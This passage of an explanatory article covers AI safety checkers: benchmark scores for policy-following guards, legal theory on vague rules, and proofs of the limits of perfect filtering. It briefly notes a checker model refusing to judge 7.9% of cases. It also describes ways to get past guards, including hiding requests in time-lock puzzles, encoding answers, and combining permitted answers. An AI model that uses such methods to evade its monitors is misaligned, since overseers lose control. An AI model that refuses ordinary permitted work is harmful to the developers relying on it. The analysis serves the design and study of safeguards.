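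The easiest policies contain rules the checker can judge one by one. About half of these rules are distractors, which are on the right subject but don't apply to anything the chatbot did. The middle level adds exceptions, which lift another rule in certain circumstances and often replace it with a new requirement. It also adds conditions, which make a rule stricter, so that an answer that would have complied now breaks it. The hardest policies keep this structure but use invented legal terms that the policy defines, such as "Contested Standing", so the checker can't rely on what it learned in training about ordinary safety rules.

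In one conversation, a start-up founder asks how to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The chatbot breaks six of the 17 rules in the easiest policy and seven of the 30 in the middle policy. Only three of the broken rules are the same. The middle policy's exceptions remove three of the original violations, and its conditions and new requirements create four others.

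| | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Average number broken | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5: exact match | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5: rule matching rate | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.5: rule disagreement rate | 10.3% | 15.3% | 30.8% |

An exact match means the checker named all the broken rules and no others. The rule matching rate gives some credit for near misses. It tests each case with four allowances, equal to 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the number of broken rules, rounded down. The checker can miss up to that many rules and wrongly add up to that many. The rate is the average over the four tests. If the chatbot broke six rules, a checker that misses one and wrongly adds one gets half credit, because 20% and 30% of six both round down to one. A checker that misses two gets no credit.

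The rule disagreement rate, where lower is better, is the checker's number of mistakes divided by the number of rules that appear on either its list or the correct list. In the same example, one missing rule and one extra rule make two mistakes among seven rules, or 29%.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average matching rate of the 12 models that received whole policies, though Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly more exact matches at the easiest and hardest levels. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of cases, and the researchers left those cases out of its scores. When a deployed checker refuses to judge, the developer has no verdict to act on.

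Some of the fall in exact matches comes simply from longer policies. If a checker judged each rule correctly with a fixed probability, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match would be:

```
16 rules at 96% each: 0.96^16 = 52%
29 rules at 96% each: 0.96^29 = 31%
33 rules at 94% each: 0.94^33 = 13%
```

These results are close to GPT-5.5's scores, although the comparison is only rough because real errors aren't independent. Having nearly twice as many rules could explain most of the drop between the first two levels, which Zhang, He and colleagues attribute to exceptions and conditions. The unfamiliar terms do seem to make each rule harder to judge.

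The researchers also looked at why models failed. With single rules, a common mistake was to react to a matching phrase without checking who said it or whether the chatbot was rejecting it. A pharmacy checker could make this mistake with an answer such as "I can't tell you to give your son two tablets". When a rule had an exception, models often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception's trigger and overlooked facts that ruled the exception out.

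### How much the scores reveal about a working checker

An exact match is a much stricter test than a safe-or-unsafe verdict. If a chatbot breaks six rules and the checker finds only one, the developer can still block the answer. *AdaGuard* reports that a small model trained for this kind of task gave the right yes-or-no verdict 89.3% of the time on a test with policies of up to 100 rules. That test resembled the model's training data, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. The exact rule matters when it determines what the developer has to do next. The pharmacy has to display the emergency number for a violation of R4, so a checker that blocks the answer under R1 would leave a parent without the number.

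Language models wrote the conversations and policies in SafePyramid, and some of the rules are odd. One rule bans explaining how to store voice data, but an exception lifts the ban if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot must then explain the storage steps and how to get parents' consent. A real company would more likely make the rule stricter for children. *GuardSet-X* (2025) draws its rules from real safety policies, which makes them more realistic but gives the researchers less control over how the rules interact.

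Some labels are also debatable. When the founder says that a boss claims to have authorization, the chatbot replies that such claims "need verification" and recommends consulting a professional. The answer key still lists this as a failure to warn that the claim needs independent legal verification. Models set the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with over 90% of those they sampled. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about a quarter of cases with 30 rules would contain at least one error, and a perfect checker would be scored as failing those cases. Zhang, He and colleagues didn't measure how trained people perform on the same task.

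Nobody appears to have published SafePyramid scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These models may do considerably better, since more reasoning helped GPT-5.5. Its matching rate at the hardest level was 14.5 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, while its score on single rules barely changed.

### Why one rule at a time works better

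OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did badly when it had to apply a whole policy with exceptions. The larger version found the exact set of broken rules in only 2.0% of those cases. The researchers then asked it about one rule at a time and combined its answers:

| Exact matches | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
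| gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

A checker given a whole policy has to find the relevant rules, work out which exceptions affect which rules, and keep track of every verdict. For the second test, the researchers paired each rule with the parts of the policy that affect it, so the model only had to answer yes or no. Its large improvement suggests that it could apply most rules individually but couldn't combine them. GPT-5.5 gained less because it was already better at combining rules, and it did slightly worse on single rules when given them separately.

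*Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* likewise reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the larger version of the model labelled content correctly under every one of several policies only 46.3% of the time.

A developer could organise a policy this way once and reuse the result, but a separate call for each of 29 rules would be slow. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster checker. It reads the conversation once, stores the result, and judges every rule against it in parallel. No rule can influence the verdict on another, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdicts. On one H100 processor, a model with 4 billion parameters judged 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in less than two seconds.

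Because the verdicts are separate, the checker can't account for R3 overriding R2. The pharmacy would have to write the exception into the question or use ordinary software to apply the priorities afterwards, much as PL-Guard does with logic. As with PL-Guard, someone also has to translate the policy first, here into narrow yes-or-no questions.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

Even a checker that never misapplied a rule would sometimes reach a bad result. Legal philosophers have studied this problem for decades, often using H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart described a core of clear cases surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones, which somebody has to decide because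 the rule's words don't settle them.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined residents who want to put a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever banned vehicles from the park was probably not thinking of monuments.

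In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Frederick Schauer (2008) defends Hart's idea that words have a core of clear meaning. He argues that a rule's words can be clear even when following them gives a bad result. A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, and it rarely fits that purpose exactly. It covers too much if it forbids things that don't harm that purpose, and too little if it allows things that do.

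Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020) give an example of both problems. Suppose officials enforcing a ban on vehicles notice that every vehicle in past cases travelled on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they treated those features as the definition of a vehicle, they would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. A rule-trained classifier could make the same kind of mistake, because it also has to infer what a rule covers from examples.

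People often correct for a poor fit between a rule and a case without realising it. A review of Schauer's essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that a baby stroller arguably counts as a "vehicle" under the plain meaning of a rule banning vehicles from a park, yet nobody sees a problem because the rule's purpose doesn't extend to strollers. The poor fit is easier to notice with an ambulance. *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the rule may cover the ambulance and that the gatekeeper should perhaps let it in anyway. A developer can make the same separation by having the checker report a violation and letting other software or a person decide whether to block the answer.

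### A dog and a nurse

The pharmacy's four rules run into these problems as soon as someone asks about an animal or works in a hospital:

| Situation | What the wording implies | What would serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks how much over-the-counter painkiller to give a dog, and the chatbot repeats the package dose | R2 permits it, and R3 covers only children | Blocking it, because human painkillers can poison dogs |
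| The dog has already swallowed some tablets | R4 applies if a dog counts as "someone" | Sending the customer to a vet instead of giving 112 |
| A nurse on a hospital ward asks for the usual adult dose of a prescription medicine | No rule forbids or permits it | Answering, if the user really is a nurse |
| The nurse asks for the package dose of a painkiller for a 9-year-old patient | R3 forbids it | Perhaps answering, for the same reason |

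R3 is too narrow to cover the dog's case. The rule is presumably meant to keep people from giving a package dose to someone it wasn't intended for, and that reason applies at least as strongly to a dog. It may also be too broad for the nurse with a 9-year-old patient.

The rules don't cover the nurse's question about an adult. R1 forbids only a dose chosen for an individual user, and R2 permits only doses of over-the-counter medicines. The policy lets the checker send a case to a pharmacist only when it can't tell whether a medicine needs a prescription, and the nurse's medicine clearly does.

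### How models interpret unclear rules

Checkers may reach different verdicts when the wording of the rules doesn't settle a case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which three models judged 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. The agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness.

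*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce such disagreement with methods from law. Five open models judged whether answers from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

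The researchers then told all five models how to interpret the rules, testing 12 strategies based on legal practice. These included a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or close to it when the models were given no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a strategy, the models usually read the rules broadly.

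In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the same interpreters and had a smaller model rewrite the rule to reduce disagreement. One model judged answers under each of the 12 strategies. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree, 0.41 when 11 of the 12 agree, and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
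|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone torture or slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Small edits to the rules removed most of the disagreement, even on 5,000 conversations that the researchers hadn't used when writing the edits. The change to the rule on torture probably helps because most answers have nothing to do with torture. A literal reader might say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but everyone can agree that the recipe follows the new rule because it doesn't promote torture.

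But the new rule is also less strict, since an answer that described slavery neutrally could break the original and satisfy the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee a rule matches its author's intent. Entropy would also be 0 if all 12 interpreters made the same mistake. If the pharmacy banned every mention of a dose, its checkers would probably agree almost perfectly, but the chatbot would be much less useful.

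Models don't always favour a rule's purpose over its text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses earlier studies in which models and people judged cases where the two conflict, such as wearing brand-new shoes in breach of a rule about shoes. Their judgements were very similar overall, though the models' answers varied less. In a simulated court case, however, *Judge AI* (2026) found that language models followed the law more closely than professional judges did and paid less attention to which party deserved sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, notes that GPT-4o had still done this when the researchers prompted it to act more like the judges. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that a checker will notice the dog just because a person would.

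### Five ways to handle what the rules omit

The pharmacy could respond to these cases in several ways:

| Response | Dose for the dog | Nurse's question about an adult | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose of each rule | Probably blocked | Depends on whether the checker believes the nurse | Less predictable verdicts |
| Block anything no rule permits | Passed unless R2 changes | Blocked | More false positives |
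| Send doubtful cases to a pharmacist | Right answer, if the checker sees the doubt | Right answer, perhaps too late | Delay and staff time |
| Revise the rules after mistakes | Blocked for later customers | Settled for later users | Early users bear the mistakes |
| Rely on the checker's judgement | Probably blocked | Could go either way | Verdicts that are hard to predict and audit |

The pharmacy might state R3's purpose, which is to stop anyone from using a dose on a person or animal it wasn't meant for. A checker could then extend the rule to the dog. But a stated purpose can also lead a checker to apply a rule too broadly. He and colleagues describe asking GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid letting humans come to harm. When told about a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, the model shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. A pharmacy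 checker that interpreted safety as broadly might block answers about how to store tablets. In the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, adding reasons to the rules made models flag only slightly more posts, so the effect may usually be small.

Setting a default is the most predictable way to handle cases the rules don't cover. It works for the nurse, although a strict default blocks a legitimate question. It doesn't help with the dog, because R2 already permits that answer. The pharmacy would first have to limit R2 to doses for people aged 12 and over, and then the default would cover dogs, cats and anything else the author forgot. This is a good reason to write permissions narrowly when the default is to block.

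Human review gives better answers but takes time. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and the checker sends 1% of them to a pharmacist, the pharmacist would need five hours to review those 100 cases at three minutes each. The nurse may need the dose sooner than that, and a customer whose dog has already eaten the tablets needs help sooner. The software should show that customer a message about contacting a vet while the case waits.

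The checker also has to identify doubtful cases. Pitis and colleagues' system returns "yes", "no" or "not applicable", but it uses "not applicable" both for irrelevant rules and for rules it can't judge from the conversation. The researchers note that a developer can ignore the irrelevant rules, while the others may need escalation. They suggest checking a rule's preconditions separately to tell the two apart.

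Revising the rules works well for false positives, because somebody can see the block and complain. The dog's case is harder to discover because the checker passes the answer, so it never appears among the flags. The pharmacy would also need to review a sample of passed answers, or look for misses with a different method, as Anthropic does with self-assessment. It could also run several checkers and review the cases where they disagree. *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that strong disagreement between models is a good predictor of gaps and contradictions in the rules. Comparing checkers could reveal problems before a customer meets them, but it won't help if every checker applies R2 literally.

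Each decision can also serve as a precedent. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how past decisions settle doubtful cases in Hart's theory, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes combining rules with example cases to guide AI systems. The pharmacy could add the dog case, with the correct label, to the examples in its policy. But each addition lengthens the policy, and new exceptions can conflict with old ones. After each revision, the pharmacy should repeat the deletion test that Li and colleagues used.

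The last option is to give the checker a general aim and let it decide. Anthropic's 2026 constitution takes roughly this approach to Claude's own behaviour. A capable model probably knows that human painkillers are dangerous for dogs, so it could protect the dog without a rule about animals. But the pharmacy couldn't tell customers or regulators in advance what the checker would block, and replacing the model might change the verdicts. He et al. argue that broad standards work in law partly because courts can review how officials interpret them, and that AI systems lack a comparable safeguard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists how to get AI systems to follow both the letter and the spirit of the law as an open question.

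For a pharmacy, the safest approach seems to be fixed rules with narrow permissions, with a pharmacist handling dosing questions the rules don't cover, because a wrong dose can do serious harm and most questions are routine. A service that recommends films could reasonably leave more to the model. None of the five responses fully solves the nurse's case, because the right answer depends on who is asking. A separate hospital account with its own rules would let the pharmacy answer the nurse without giving the same answer to anyone who claims to be a nurse.

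## What can be proved about perfect checking

Even if a developer wrote rules that clearly classified every possible answer as forbidden or permitted, a checker could still misapply them. Better engineering could remove every mistake for some rules, but mathematicians have proved that it can't for others.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. "Does this text contain the number 112?" is decidable because a computer can check each position in the text and then stop.

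Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Suppose such a program existed, called Tester. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Tester to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary runs forever if Tester outputs yes and stops if Tester outputs no. When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what Tester predicts, so Tester can't always be right.

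### The theorem and its proof

Amer, Kinczel and Long applied this idea to checkers in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). They call a checker exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a checker can block everything or pass everything. They proved that if a language model can produce any finite text, an exact checker exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden.

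If such an algorithm exists, the developer can use it as the checker. To prove the other direction, suppose an exact checker exists and someone wants to know whether the rules forbid a particular text.

1. The checker judges an answer together with a prompt, so the first task is to find a prompt that can lead to this text. Try every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces the text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
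2. Give the checker that prompt and the text.
3. The checker is exact, so its verdict is correct.

These steps are an algorithm for deciding whether any text is forbidden. If no such algorithm can exist, an exact checker can't exist either. The search would be too slow to use in practice, but decidability requires only that it finish.

For an undecidable rule, every checker is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a checker were wrong about only 500 texts, adding a table of 500 corrections would make it exact, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, a checker that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones, and a checker that never blocks a permitted text must miss infinitely many forbidden ones. Using a better language model as the checker doesn't remove this limit, because the model is still an algorithm. Random choices don't remove it either, because for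 some text a randomised checker will be wrong at least half the time.

### Banned phrases and running programs

Small changes to a rule can make it decidable or undecidable:

| What the rule forbids | Can an algorithm decide it? |
|---|---|
| Any text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by reading the text once |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No |
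| Programs that delete files within their first million steps | Yes, by running them for a million steps in isolation |
| Programs that ever delete files | No |

A checker for banned phrases can read a text of 2,000 characters in 2,000 steps and never make a mistake. It may still offer little protection, because people can express the same idea in other words.

To see why the last rule is undecidable, take any program P and put it inside a new program:

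```
run P, with no outside effects
delete the user's files
```

The new program deletes the files only if P stops. So a checker that could always tell whether such programs delete files could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this argument to almost any rule about what programs do. A checker can run a harmful program and eventually see the harm, but no general method can confirm that every safe program is safe.

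Many rules in the earlier examples fit neither category. The pharmacy's ban on personal doses, for example, doesn't define an exact set of texts until someone settles the unclear cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to it yet.

### What the theorem leaves open

Every deployed model has a limit on the length of its answers, so it can produce only finitely many of them. A table listing the correct verdict for each answer would be an exact checker, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any model in use. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>500</sup> possible answers of just 100 tokens, so nobody could build the table. Amer and colleagues also proved that, for an undecidable rule, no single algorithm can produce the right checker for every length limit. They don't claim that an exact checker for any particular limit would be unavailable or require a lot of computation.

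The theorem also gives no error rate, and infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice. A table could list the texts that make up more than 99% of a model's output, each with the correct label. A checker that passed only the texts labeled as permitted in the table would never pass a forbidden text, and would wrongly block less than 1% of outputs. Such a checker exists for any rule and any percentage below 100, though there may be no general way to find the correct labels. So the theorem gives no reason to think that checkers are useless.

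If a rule forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can examine the code of every possible checker and determine whether it ever misses a violation. This holds even for a ban on one phrase, because infinitely many texts can contain it. A developer can still prove that a particular checker never misses, but a regulator can't rely on one automatic test to certify every checker.

### A proof that claims too much

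In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for a much broader limit. He adapts Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable truths to conclude that, for any policy, some prompts will evade it. NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof quotes him as saying there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

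The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a checker can't prove some true statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Such a statement describes how far someone could compress the prompt, not whether the rules forbid it. A checker can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Vassilev's argument has a gap, because it would also apply to a list of banned phrases. Infinitely many prompts contain a banned phrase, yet a simple program catches them all. A system that blocks every prompt is also robust against every attack, though it is useless.

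NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. That is good advice, but the history of jailbreaks supports it better than the proof does.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A checker that reads a program has to predict what the program will do, while a monitor watches it run and can stop each action before it happens. Amer and colleagues proved that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions is forbidden. Deciding this is often much easier than judging the program's text.

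In the file-deletion example, a monitor lets P run for as long as it takes and intervenes only if the next action is to delete a file, so it doesn't need to determine whether P will stop. A rule can also depend on earlier actions. If a company forbids an AI agent from sending anything outside the company after opening customer records, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened any.

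Exact monitoring requires someone to specify the forbidden actions exactly and a monitor that can see every action and stop it. Deployed agents can meet these requirements for some actions. A company could send all payments through software that refuses any above €1,000 without approval. The limit would hold even if someone jailbroke the agent, but not if the agent had another way to pay. Developers can easily overlook such a route, as Anthropic did when its classifiers missed its contractor traffic for eleven months.

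Monitoring actions loses its advantage when the rule forbids the text itself. If a rule forbids giving someone instructions for a weapon, delivering the answer is the forbidden action, so the monitor has to judge the answer first. Checking actions is therefore the better choice when an agent can do only a few kinds of serious damage, such as moving money or deleting data. When a chatbot's answers are the main danger, the monitor has to judge the text.

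### Answers that a recipient decodes or combines

The theorem treats a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered what the recipient can do with a text. They argue that an encoded answer should be just as forbidden as the original if the user knows how to decode it.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the checker receives only the answer, with no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Some transformation turns a forbidden answer into a permitted one, such as a soup recipe. The recipe could therefore be the forbidden answer in disguise, so the checker has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the checker can only forbid everything or permit everything, even when answers have a length limit.

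Deployed systems only partly meet these assumptions. Models can apply many transformations, especially when they can run code, but disguising an answer often makes it less accurate. A user who doesn't already know a specific forbidden answer also couldn't write a transformation that turns it into a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use general methods, such as encryption. The output would usually look like nonsense. A checker could block such output, but it would also block some harmless data.

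The proof also doesn't cover a checker that reads the request and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this in *Position* (2024), a revised version of the paper. Such a checker can see any instructions for the disguise, but working out what complicated instructions will do can be as hard as predicting what a program will do.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that permitted answers can combine into forbidden knowledge. Suppose a company's chatbot may reveal average salaries but not anyone's individual salary. In one conversation, an employee learns that the five people in a department earn €52,000 on average. In another, the employee learns that the four who aren't managers earn €45,000 on average. The manager's salary follows:

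```
5 × 52,000 − 4 × 45,000 = 80,000
```

A checker that judges each conversation separately finds no violation in either answer. The argument does not depend on disguised text, and it applies to any kind of rule. In the worst case, a model with only two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, over thousands of conversations.

How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. For example, every forbidden text is made of permitted letters, but the letters don't help someone who doesn't know how to arrange them. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to obtain and easy to put together. Deployed systems largely fit the assumption that a checker examines one conversation at a time, and even checks across conversations miss what a user learns from other companies' models.

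### Requests that a faster checker can't recognise

An exact checker could exist and still be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

The best-known puzzle starts with a number and squares it again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 33 and a starting number of 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and so on. After a million squarings the result is 31. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can get there much faster:

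```
(3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20
2^1,000,000 leaves remainder 16 when divided by 20
2^16 leaves remainder 31 when divided by 33
```

Anyone can spot the repeating pattern when the numbers are this small, but cryptographers believe that if the primes are large enough, someone who doesn't know them has no shortcut, and that extra processors don't help.

Ball and colleagues describe an attacker who hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle that looks like random digits. Language models choose words partly at random, so the attacker can use one to write an innocent-looking prompt, with the puzzle's digits in place of the random numbers. The guarded model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. If such puzzles exist, no checker that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

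The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The assumption about the guarded model is much less realistic, because the researchers built in a procedure for finding and solving the puzzle. They acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived but argue that an outside body checking models it can't inspect needs a filter that works for all of them. That is a fair point about a regulator, but a developer only needs a checker that works for its own model.

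The proof also assumes that the checker can't use the model's internals, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's probes or self-assessment, which do. Those methods might still miss such an attack.

A checker that reads answers might catch the harm after the model has unlocked the request, so Ball and colleagues proved a separate result about outputs. For any model, they can construct another model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient checker can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. This holds even if the checker uses more computation than the model, but it requires harm that becomes apparent only after more computation than the checker can perform. When harm is easy to recognise, they say, building an output checker is trivial. Plain instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to this easy case than a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

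The theorems concern the worst case, and the result about outputs implies that even a checker with more computing power than the model can fail. The theorems therefore don't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability as a general rule. For ordinary models, a developer has to measure how much protection extra computation provides.

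### A claim that a developer can test

Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a promise that a system will never produce something with a tolerated error rate, under a stated use and against a stated adversary. The pharmacy couldn't justify the claim that its chatbot never gives a dose for a young child. It could make a narrower one:

- **Use:** questions that customers ask on its website, in the same proportions as last month.
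- **Tolerated errors:** the checker blocks at most 0.1% of permitted answers and passes at most 1% of forbidden ones.
- **Adversary:** people who use the public website and make up to 1,000 attempts each. At most one in 20 succeeds.
- **Review:** a pharmacist examines reported mistakes every week.

The rule that gave the upper limit for failed attacks also applies here. If the checker blocked none of 3,000 permitted answers, that would support the 0.1% figure at 95% confidence. Supporting the 1% figure at the same confidence would take 300 forbidden answers with no misses. Forbidden answers are rare in ordinary traffic, so the pharmacy would probably have to write many of them itself, and those might be easier to catch than real ones.

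The adversary needs a separate limit because a low average error rate can hide successful attacks. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected harm per use:

```
share of uses by attackers × their success rate × harm per success
```

If attackers account for one use in 100,000 and succeed 1% of the time, a billion uses will produce about 100 successful attacks, even if the checker never makes a mistake for anyone else.

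Amer and colleagues also want developers to count the harm a checker causes by withholding information. If the pharmacy's checker blocks answers that mention a child's dose, it may also block a warning not to exceed that dose.
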